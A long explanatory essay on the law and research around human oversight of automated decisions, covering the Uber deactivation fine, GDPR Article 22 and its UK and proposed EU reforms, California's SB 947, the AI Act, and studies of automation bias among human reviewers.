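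Uber's systems monitored how people drove and how customers rated them. When the software flagged possible fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account, which stopped the driver from earning through Uber. It could flag drivers for taking detours that raised the fare or for accepting trips without intending to finish them. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation and, if they persisted, to a permanent one.

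The authority found that these were solely automated decisions with significant effects. The French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes this finding to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the decisions, which breached a separate duty in Article 13.

Sterling (2026), in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports Uber's reply that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that no suspected fraudster lost an account permanently without human review. Even if this is correct, the suspensions were still automated decisions, because the software had stopped the driver's income before any person was involved. PPC Land quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should have been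 looked at first by a human being". A later review can serve as a safeguard where one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, but it does not make the earlier decision a human one.

The authority says that computers sometimes permanently deactivated drivers for low ratings, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated such decisions. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) gives a slightly different version, in which Uber "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. Uber also says that its current policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. The authority accepts that the violations have stopped, but that does not remedy the earlier ones.

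Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes other years and drivers suspended for other reasons, such as suspected fraud. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover. The fine is about 1.85 percent of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4 percent. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

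A case is harder to decide when a company says that people reviewed the decision than when no human was involved. Amsterdam's courts had already faced such a case, in which Uber argued that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed suspected fraud before it deactivated drivers. The district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the court of appeal reversed the result for most of the drivers concerned, because Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. It was reasonable to expect Uber to provide evidence of what its reviewers did, since it had better access to that evidence than the drivers.

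### The proposed rewriting of Article 22

No amendment to Article 22 had been adopted by early December 2026, but one was pending. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would turn the right in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The three existing exceptions would stay, but an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

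At present, an organisation that could reasonably have used an officer struggles to argue that automation was necessary. The addition would remove most of that difficulty. The law firm Steptoe, in its summary *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*, expects the proposal to "significantly alter" the EU's approach to automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have looked different under the new text. That is probably right about the contract exception, but Uber would still have had to inform its drivers and offer them human intervention, since the proposal keeps those safeguards.

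A draft compromise among the member states appeared to remove the proposal's changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that talks with Parliament and the Commission come next. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by GDPR-OMNIBUS, a website that campaigns on the reform.

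Other parts of the package could affect the same people. Netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers had used data access requests to defend their rights at work. Without such data, a driver may not know that software made the decision and so may have no reason to cite Article 22.

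### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. EU law forbids significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, while British law now generally permits them if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation still needs one of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data.

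Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so a nominal signature does not exempt a decision from the rules. Anyone assessing the involvement must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A British court could therefore reach much the same result as SCHUFA when an officer merely passes on a score. British courts may take that ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because the EU Court made it after Britain left the EU.

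The main surviving ban is in Article 22B. An organisation may not make a significant decision solely by automated means if the decision relies even partly on sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin. The exceptions are where there is explicit consent, or where a contract or law requires or allows the decision and there is a substantial public interest. Article 22B also bans solely automated significant decisions that rely on a new legal ground called "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes such as preventing crime.

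For all other significant automated decisions, Article 22C requires measures that inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D allows a minister to make regulations stating that certain kinds of case do or do not involve a person meaningfully. A minister could use that power to close a loophole, or to count minimal review as meaningful involvement, which would remove the safeguards from everyone whose case is of that kind.

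HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions of August 2025 came before the new articles. If HMRC now suspended payments whenever travel records matched, without an official looking first, each suspension would be a significant automated decision. Britain's data protection rules would allow it if HMRC had a legal ground, used no sensitive data, notified claimants and let them reach an official who could restore the payment. Claimants might well go without money until the official did so. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR would instead require a statute that authorised the automated suspension and contained its own safeguards, since a benefit claimant has no contract with the tax office and can hardly be said to consent.

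### "Solely" and "primarily" in California

California has taken a third approach, for a narrower group of decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, having vetoed a similar bill the year before, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). From 1 July 2027, the act applies to employers, including public ones, when they discipline or dismiss employees, but not when they hire. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text and the earlier versions.

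The act sorts decisions by how much the employer relied on the system's output, which can be a score, a classification or a recommendation.

| The employer's reliance on the output | What the act requires |
|---|---|
| Solely | The employer may not discipline or dismiss on this basis |
| Primarily | A person must corroborate the decision, and the employee must receive a written notice |
| Neither | No corroboration or notice |

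If the employee asks, an employer that relied primarily on a system must also describe the data about them that it used. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

California's "primarily" is close to the EU Court's "draws strongly", but the consequences differ. In the EU, strong reliance can make the output itself a solely automated decision, which is unlawful unless an exception applies. In California, primary reliance is lawful once a person has corroborated the result. California's ban on sole reliance, however, has no exception for an individual employee's consent or contract. A collective agreement can waive the act if it contains other protections, and some federal defence and aviation work is exempt.

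The boundary between the two words is unclear. Fisher Phillips' *California set to restrict AI use in the workplace*, written about the vetoed bill, warned employers that there was no clear guidance on where it lies. SB 947 uses the same words but reduces the practical problem by placing the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone has shown that a system played a part, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it met the act's requirements.

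Corroboration is the weaker part because the reviewer may use the data that went into the output, as well as personnel files, managers' evaluations or interviews. If a warehouse system records a worker as absent for three days because her badge failed, a reviewer can comply with the wording by confirming three absences in the badge data, without learning that she was at work. Michigan's investigators could have made the same kind of check on wages that the computer had spread over a quarter.

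An earlier version of the act was stricter. According to a California Legislature analysis, it required a person to conduct an independent investigation whenever a system assisted in the decision, and it banned using customer ratings as the only or main input. The final act contains neither rule. The legislature also removed individual workers' right to sue for damages, replaced "worker" with "employee", and took "deactivation" out of the main rules. Because California treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors, the act would probably give drivers like Uber's no protection.

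The penalties are also modest. An employer pays $500 per violation, although a court can add punitive damages. If California had applied only the fixed penalty to the 126 deactivations Uber mentioned, at one violation each, the total would have been $63,000.

### A ranked list whose lower half nobody opens

A city advertises jobs and receives 1,000 applications. Software ranks them and recommends interviewing the top 500 applicants and rejecting the rest. The recruiters see all 1,000 names on their screens but open only the top 500 files. On the closing date, the city sends rejection letters to the bottom 500. Of the software's 50 wrong recommendations, 20 are in the top half and 30 are in the bottom half, so the city rejects 30 applicants who should have been interviewed.

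| | Files opened | Files not opened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Right recommendations | 480 | 470 | 950 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

If the recruiters examine the upper half perfectly, they catch all 20 wrong recommendations there. They still accept the other 30, which are in files they don't open, so their over-reliance rate is 60 percent.

After SCHUFA, it is hard to see these 500 rejections as anything but solely automated under the GDPR. Each applicant's place on the list settled the outcome, and nobody considered whether any particular applicant in the lower half should get an interview. The GDPR's preamble also mentions online recruitment as an example of a significant effect. The city would probably say that its recruiters chose the cut-off and were free to scroll down, but choosing a cut-off is a decision about how to run the recruitment,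 not about any particular applicant. If an outside company supplied the ranking, that company might have made the automated decision and might owe the applicants an explanation.

The city could then claim that automation was necessary for entering into employment contracts. EU regulators accept in their guidance that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. The claim is much weaker with 1,000 applications, which a few recruiters could read in several weeks. Even if the claim succeeded, a rejected applicant could ask for a person to review her file. Under *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, she could also ask what would have changed the result. In a ranking, the answer depends partly on the other applicants, so the city should tell her where the cut-off fell as well as how her own data counted. A useful answer would be, for example, "Two more years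 of experience would have placed you 480th."

In Britain, the rejections in the lower half would again count as solely automated, since nobody took a meaningful part in them. The city could still reject people this way if it had a legal ground and provided the safeguards. It would have to tell all 500 about the automated decision and give them a way to reach someone who could reconsider it. Of the 30 wrongly rejected applicants, the number who then get an interview would depend largely on how many ask for reconsideration. The arrangement is more likely to be unlawful if the ranking uses sensitive data. For instance, a model that marks applicants down for a gap in employment may be using health data if the application explains that the gap was for cancer treatment.

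The answers change if a low place on the list is favourable. In Rotterdam's ranking of benefit recipients by fraud risk, most people's scores led to no investigation, so they lost nothing. A complaint under Article 22 would make more sense from someone near the top, and would depend on whether being selected significantly affected that person before an officer looked at the case.

SB 947 does not protect the job applicants, because it covers only discipline and dismissal. Suppose a Californian company must cut 500 of its 1,000 warehouse jobs. Software ranks the staff, managers read the top 500 files to assign people to new posts, and the company dismisses the other 500 people without anyone reading their files. That looks like relying solely on the system, which the act forbids, and the company could not defend itself by saying that managers had chosen the number of jobs to cut. If a manager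 opened each of the lower 500 files, checked the score against the attendance data behind it and then signed the dismissal, the company could argue that it had relied primarily, not solely, on the software and had corroborated the result. But if the system had recorded an employee's approved sick leave as unexplained absence, she could still lose her job, because the manager would be checking her score against the same incorrect data.

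## What makes a person's involvement meaningful

A manager who checks a dismissal score against the attendance data behind it takes part in the decision, but she cannot discover that the data are wrong, even with more time or a higher rank. Meaningful involvement is defined by information, competence, time and authority, but the reviewer must also be able to override the system without being penalized, and the affected person needs a way to contest the result. When any of these six conditions is missing, there is evidence of its absence.

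| Condition | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Independent information | The officer sees only the output and the data that produced it |
| Competence | Officers cannot describe a kind of case that the system tends to get wrong |
| Time | The logged time per case is shorter than it takes to read the file |
| Authority | An override needs a supervisor's approval, but an acceptance does not |
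| Freedom from penalty | The office examines officers' overrides and never their acceptances |
| A route to contest | The decision letter names nobody who can change the result |

A single sign that a person's involvement isn't meaningful is a reason to look closer, not proof. An office might have supervisors approve overrides because its officers often make bad ones, though this will also discourage good overrides.

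### How the conditions fail in practice

Independent information can be a claimant's payslips, the transcript of an interview or a telephone call. AI summaries make this condition harder to meet, because a busy officer may rely on the summary instead of reading the file. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) identifies a risk that inaccurate information will enter asylum decisions, and finds no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of those decisions. An explanation of the output does not replace the underlying record. In its 2025 paper discussing Durham's HART, the EDPS warns that explanations mostly clarify how a system handles routine cases and can give officers false confidence in the unusual ones.

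Competence means knowing both the law and how the system fails. In the Basque Country, judges began to use a risk score for severe partner violence produced by a tool developed for the police. The EDPS reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the score and were unsure how to use it in their decisions.

Time is the easiest condition to check. If a file takes 20 minutes to read, 1,000 recommendations need about 333 hours, or nine weeks of one officer's work. An office that gives one officer only a week allows about two minutes per file, which makes it impossible to read most of them.

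People may have formal authority to override a system but be unable to use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland's employment offices sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

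Overriding a tool can be risky for an officer even when nobody forbids it. If an officer releases a suspect whom the tool rated as high risk, and the suspect then attacks someone, the file shows that the officer chose to release him. An officer who wrongly detains a suspect on the tool's advice seldom hears about the mistake, because nobody learns what the suspect would have done if released.

Removing the penalty may not be enough, however. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests first. The EDPS adopts a list of conditions from Sterz and colleagues that includes "fitting intentions",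 meaning that the officer wants to reduce the risks to the people affected. An outsider can hardly observe an officer's intentions, but targets based only on the number of finished files are a fair indication of what an office wants from its staff.

A route to contest the decision is part of meaningful involvement, even though it usually opens after the decision is made, because successful objections are one of the few ways an office can learn which wrong recommendations its officers accepted. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) includes "contestability" among three tests of human involvement, alongside controllability and authority. Crick, who is chief scientific adviser at a British government department but writes in a personal capacity, points out that people may not know that AI influenced a decision, and may learn little about their own case from a general account of how a system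 works.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to judge how much danger a victim of domestic violence faces. Outside auditors found that officers accepted its recommendation 95 percent of the time. The EDPS says this figure may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers judge for themselves. The figure is compatible with both explanations, because officers who judged every case correctly would also follow 95 percent of the recommendations if the other 5 percent were wrong.

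In the caseload of 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, four officers might perform as follows.

| Officer | Overrides | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Examines every file and never errs | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Catches some errors and makes others | 58 | 20 | 38 |
| Rejects 58 recommendations at random | 58 | About 3 | About 55 |

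The last two officers have the same override rate, but one catches about seven times as many errors as the other. The rate also depends on how accurate the system is. If the supplier improved it until only 5 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, the perfect officer's override rate would fall from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, even though the officer was just as careful.

Green notes that some official guidance nevertheless treats frequent agreement with a system as a sign that its decisions are solely automated. A manager who took this literally might set a quota for overrides. If she demanded 100 from this caseload, even the perfect officer would have to reject 50 correct recommendations. Green advises improving or abandoning an algorithm that needs a great many overrides.

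### What official bodies ask for

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has the most practical test. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its findings on automated recruitment, it treats a person's involvement as meaningful if they can really influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most of the employers it dealt with thought they used their tools only for decision support, but the evidence it saw indicated that in practice they were making solely automated decisions.

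The ICO gives the example of a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO says these rejections are solely automated, even though she clicks the button to reject the candidates. A single recruitment round can therefore contain both decision support and full automation, and the successful candidates are the most likely to have had a person consider them.

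This case goes a little further than the ranked list whose lower half nobody opens, because the manager does look at the red candidates, though not properly. The ICO does not say how long a proper look takes. It rejects the common defence that people helped set the scoring model's weights, because they did so long before any candidate applied. Employers can either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about each candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards that British law requires. The ICO was consulting on its draft guidance on the reformed rules when it published these findings.

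The EU position is similar. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) cites European guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". As a precaution, the EDPS adds that when officers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, their office should presume that the system is working on its own and organise oversight accordingly. The EDPS does not present its paper as legal interpretation.

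The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Crick quotes its view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. This standard is hard to meet because anyone who has seen a score has been influenced by it to some extent. Crick would also require that reviewers have the permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available.

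Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee also recommends safeguards beyond the reviewer. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need prior approval, and organisations would have to state when they use AI with significant effects on people and explain what they use it for.

The UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15 without a vote on 6 October 2026. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Yuval Shany describes it as the council's first detailed resolution solely on AI's effects on human rights. The resolution's preamble calls for "meaningful human oversight and access to effective remedies", alongside transparency, explainability and accountability. The council's resolutions do not bind states, so a claimant could cite this one to support an argument but could not sue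 for a breach of it.

American bills are less consistent. SSRC's *Co-opting or centering the human worker in the digital age*, an overview of such legislation, finds that some require "oversight" and others "significant oversight", "meaningful review" or "affirmative review". The bills often leave unclear whether a person must make the initial decision or only hear an appeal.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

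The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Article 14 covers high-risk AI, which includes many systems for asylum, criminal justice, recruitment and public benefits. The company that develops a system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

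Article 26 also requires the deployer, meaning the office or employer that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum review time or protects an officer from a manager's displeasure for overriding the system.

The act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where these systems are most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

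These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus's separate law on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Complying with Article 14 does not settle whether a decision is solely automated under the GDPR. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses "on the loop" for people who supervise a system and intervene only when necessary. Someone who watches a dashboard while software rejects 1,000 applicants, and who can stop it at any time, may provide much of the oversight Article 14 requires, but she takes no part in any individual rejection. If an officer reads every file and decides each case herself, her oversight still falls short of Article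 14 if nobody has told her where the system tends to fail.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. They believe the act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they object that the duty falls on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer instead or as well. Automation bias arises in the deployer's office. The provider can influence it through design, but it also depends on the overseer's motivation, the organisation and the setting, over which the provider has little control. The act places the duty on the provider because it follows EU product safety law, which focuses on whoever makes the product.

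Article 26 partly answers Laux and Ruschemeier's objection because it places a duty on the deployer, but competent people can still over-rely on a system if they have no time to check it. Suppose a provider's system warns officers about over-reliance at every login, but the welfare office that bought it allows two minutes per file. The provider has arguably done its duty, and the office can say that it chose trained officers with the power to override the system.

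Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone could enforce the awareness duty. To prove that automation bias occurred, an authority would have to know what the officer would have decided without the AI, and for many decisions nobody can be certain what the right outcome was. Even in the caseload of 1,000, which assumes 50 wrong recommendations, an officer who accepted 30 of them might have made some of the same mistakes without the AI.

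They therefore ask whether the act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly and not just require awareness of it. They suggest that the technical standards being drafted for the act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. This would be most useful if it led to trials in which officers use the system, because an authority can ask to see the results. Awareness is harder to check, and a warning on a screen is poor evidence of it.

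### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone obeys them. He examined 41 policies on oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officers keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" involvement without defining it precisely. He concludes that most research gives little reason to expect people to catch an algorithm's errors reliably. The rules still make a faulty system look safe, so a public body can adopt one it would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

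Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. It required a list of warnings about the tool and relied on judges to use their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show judges a score that is not allowed to change any.

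The court seems to have wanted judges to treat the score as one factor among several, as they would a probation report, without letting it decide the sentence. This assumes that judges can tell how much the score has influenced them, but Green cites studies in which people, without noticing, shifted their attention towards the factors that an algorithm emphasised.

Oversight rules also shift blame to officers. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green agrees that the investigation was poor but holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they had introduced a poorly tested technology, known to have low accuracy on Black faces, in a mostly Black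 city. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

The EDPS also warns against scapegoating the operator. When an operator misses an alert, the EDPS recommends asking why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage.

Green proposes that public bodies should have to justify a system before they use it. The agency would first publish a written case that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and, if officers are to oversee it, evidence from experiments that they can do so. The public or an elected body would then review the case and could refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments may not use the technology until the council has discussed their reports in public and approved it.

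Whether an algorithm is suitable for a decision depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone when the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. The algorithm can do most or all of the work when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

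One reply is that better training and design could make oversight work. Green calls this an open empirical question and mentions promising methods, such as asking officers for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's recommendation. He remains sceptical because agencies tend to adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff, who then have to check those predictions.

Another reply to Green is that officers do more than correct predictions. Crick cites work by Crootof and colleagues, who point out that people in such systems may also be there to justify a decision, be accountable for it, slow the process down or deal with the public. Evidence that officers are bad at improving risk scores does not show that they are bad at listening to a claimant who brings new documents. Green's conclusion is therefore strongest where the officer has only the score and the file.

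Green's claim about false legitimacy also needs a limit. Almost any safeguard makes a risky system easier to approve, and if the safeguard works, some of that approval is deserved. Green answers that some systems are unjust even when accurate, for example because they expand surveillance, and that good oversight would only make these harder to oppose. This argument supports banning such systems, but not removing an effective check from a system that calculates housing benefit. Green himself does not want public bodies to let algorithms run without human oversight.

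Advance justification has weaknesses. Officers in a trial know that researchers are watching, so they may work more carefully than they would with sixty files waiting. An elected council may care little about suspects or benefit claimants, who are often unpopular. A justification can also rest on misleading information, as Robodebt's Cabinet proposal did. But a published justification gives critics specific claims to check and makes it harder for leaders to blame a caseworker later.

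### The duty to inquire in British public law

British public law already requires authorities to inform themselves before they decide, and that duty matters most when an officer is meaningfully involved. The right to contest under Article 22C covers only solely automated decisions, so a claimant loses it once a person takes a real part, however strongly the AI influenced the result. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the older duty should apply to recommendations from AI. (Aziz Huq, who proposed the right to a well-calibrated machine decision, is a different scholar.)

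The duty comes from the *Tameside* case of 1976. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, and drop an approved plan to replace them. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate with the selection. The education secretary doubted that the council could finish it in time and ordered the council to carry out the plan. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary lost because he had not established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers.

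Samiul Huq would have authorities examine the system as well as the facts of a case. An authority that relies substantially on a system's recommendation should find out whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is. For example, a council that stops housing benefit because a fraud model flagged the claim should know how often the model is wrong about people with irregular wages. Without knowing this, its officers may examine each claim carefully and still give the model's warning far too much weight.

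The courts do not require much inquiry, however. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the authority mainly decides how far to inquire. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. Paul Craig, the author of a standard textbook on administrative law, questions whether this is enough and suggests that courts review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights. Samiul Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an authority depends on a system, the more the system's reliability matters to whether the decision is rational.

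The difference would matter in a borderline case. A council that had never asked for error figures could lose under either approach. A council that had read the supplier's accuracy study, but not noticed that it left out people with irregular wages, might well pass the existing test. A claimant would have a better chance against it under Craig's.

Because the duty falls on the authority, the council cannot defend itself by blaming a careless caseworker. But a claimant can invoke the duty only if she knows the council used a model, and many people never find out. Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee, says in its announcement *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that making sure people know when AI is used in decisions about them is fundamental to the committee's proposals.

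## Automation bias and how it is measured

A council can know how often its fraud model is wrong without knowing how often its officers notice. In the caseload of 1,000 recommendations, the officer accepted 30 of the 50 wrong ones. She may have trusted the system too much. But the files may also have contained nothing to show that those recommendations were wrong, or she might have made the same mistakes without the system. Only excessive trust counts as automation bias, and most of the effort in measuring it goes into ruling out the other two explanations.

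### Bias, complacency, reasonable trust and aversion

Automation bias means giving a system's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. Suppose a model recommends stopping a man's housing benefit because payroll data show that he has a job, but his file contains a letter from the employer saying that he left in March. An officer who accepts the recommendation shows automation bias. If there were no letter, and the man had not answered the council's questions, accepting it would be a reasonable mistake.

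Some reliance on a good system is sensible. The system in the caseload is right 95 percent of the time, so an officer who ignored it would throw away useful information. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe the aim as trust that matches what the system can do. This is hard to achieve because accuracy encourages over-reliance, as an officer sees less reason to check a system the longer it has been right.

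Complacency means checking too little. An officer who has stopped opening files is complacent in all 1,000 cases, although she can accept a wrong recommendation as a result in at most 50 of them. Automation bias concerns the weight she gives the output when she decides, so she can show it even after reading the whole file. Researchers disagree about whether bias and complacency are separate phenomena, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. The difference matters to a public body because its logs may record which documents an officer opened, but not how she weighed them.

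The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means giving an output too little weight because it comes from a machine. People's trust can fall sharply after they see a system fail, especially the first time. Experts can also underweight an output without any general dislike of machines. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment that professional radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions and wrongly treated them as statistically independent of their own information. In the caseload, aversion would appear among the 38 right recommendations that the officer rejected, though she may simply have misread some of those files.

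### Errors of commission and omission

Much of the early research took place in aviation, where computers had begun to plan routes and detect faults as well as fly the plane. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew with computerised cockpits and looked for two kinds of error. They describe the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

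A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when the officer stops the man's benefit despite the employer's letter. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an officer does not notice that a claimant qualifies for a disability supplement. The 1,000 recommendations include such cases only if a missing alert counts as a recommendation to do nothing. Otherwise an office can have a very low over-reliance rate and still miss many people whom the software did not flag.

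*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on the work with Mosier, describes an experiment that shows both errors. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that signalled when to respond. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

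Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. (Elsewhere Skitka gives accuracy on these events as 65 percent with the aid and 97 percent without it, but the 65 percent does not quite match an average of 2.44 misses.) Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Those who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

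The aid still improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A public body could see a similar improvement in its average and not notice that its officers had begun to make mistakes they would not have made alone.

Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two errors beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. This gives some support to the AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, although students given the explanation still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.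 The result for pairs is less relevant to the Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match, because Skitka's pairs shared a screen.

### Attention, and three ways to miss a letter

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) proposed that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once, because manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Their review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results with students suggest a slightly weaker conclusion, since explaining the errors reduced one kind by a third.

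If attention is limited, an officer can go wrong even when she does open the file. She can miss the point of the employer's letter in three ways:

- Not looking: she never opens the letter.
- Looking and discounting: she reads it, but assumes that the payroll data are newer and therefore right.
- Looking without seeing: she opens it and runs her eyes down the page, but does not take in the date because she already expects him to have a job.

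A log would show only that an officer never opened the letter. More time would help her if she used it to read. An officer who discounts the letter needs to know how often payroll data are out of date. If an officer opened the letter but didn't take in its contents, requiring her to open every document would change nothing.

Skitka investigated whether people who make commission errors fail to check other information or check it and discount it. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. Skitka told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. Across 18 variations, the students showed no overall preference for the computer and usually chose the more reliable source. A similar experiment about a car gave the same result. Skitka concluded that people make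 commission errors mainly because they do not check other information.

This is plausible for a busy cockpit, but the students had exact reliability figures, which a caseworker comparing a fraud score with a letter almost never has. The average also hides differences between people. In the plane scenario, one group of students consistently leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges. An office where a few officers always side with the software could have a serious problem that its average does not show.

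### What to compare an officer with

The 60 percent over-reliance rate in the caseload therefore does not measure automation bias. If an equally skilled officer decided the same 50 cases from the files alone and got 18 wrong, the system would account for about 12 of the 30 mistakes. If that officer also got 30 wrong, there would be no evidence of bias, only of difficult cases. Even a good comparison gives only a rate for a group of cases and cannot identify which 12 decisions the system changed, so Laux and Ruschemeier are right that bias is hard to prove in an individual case.

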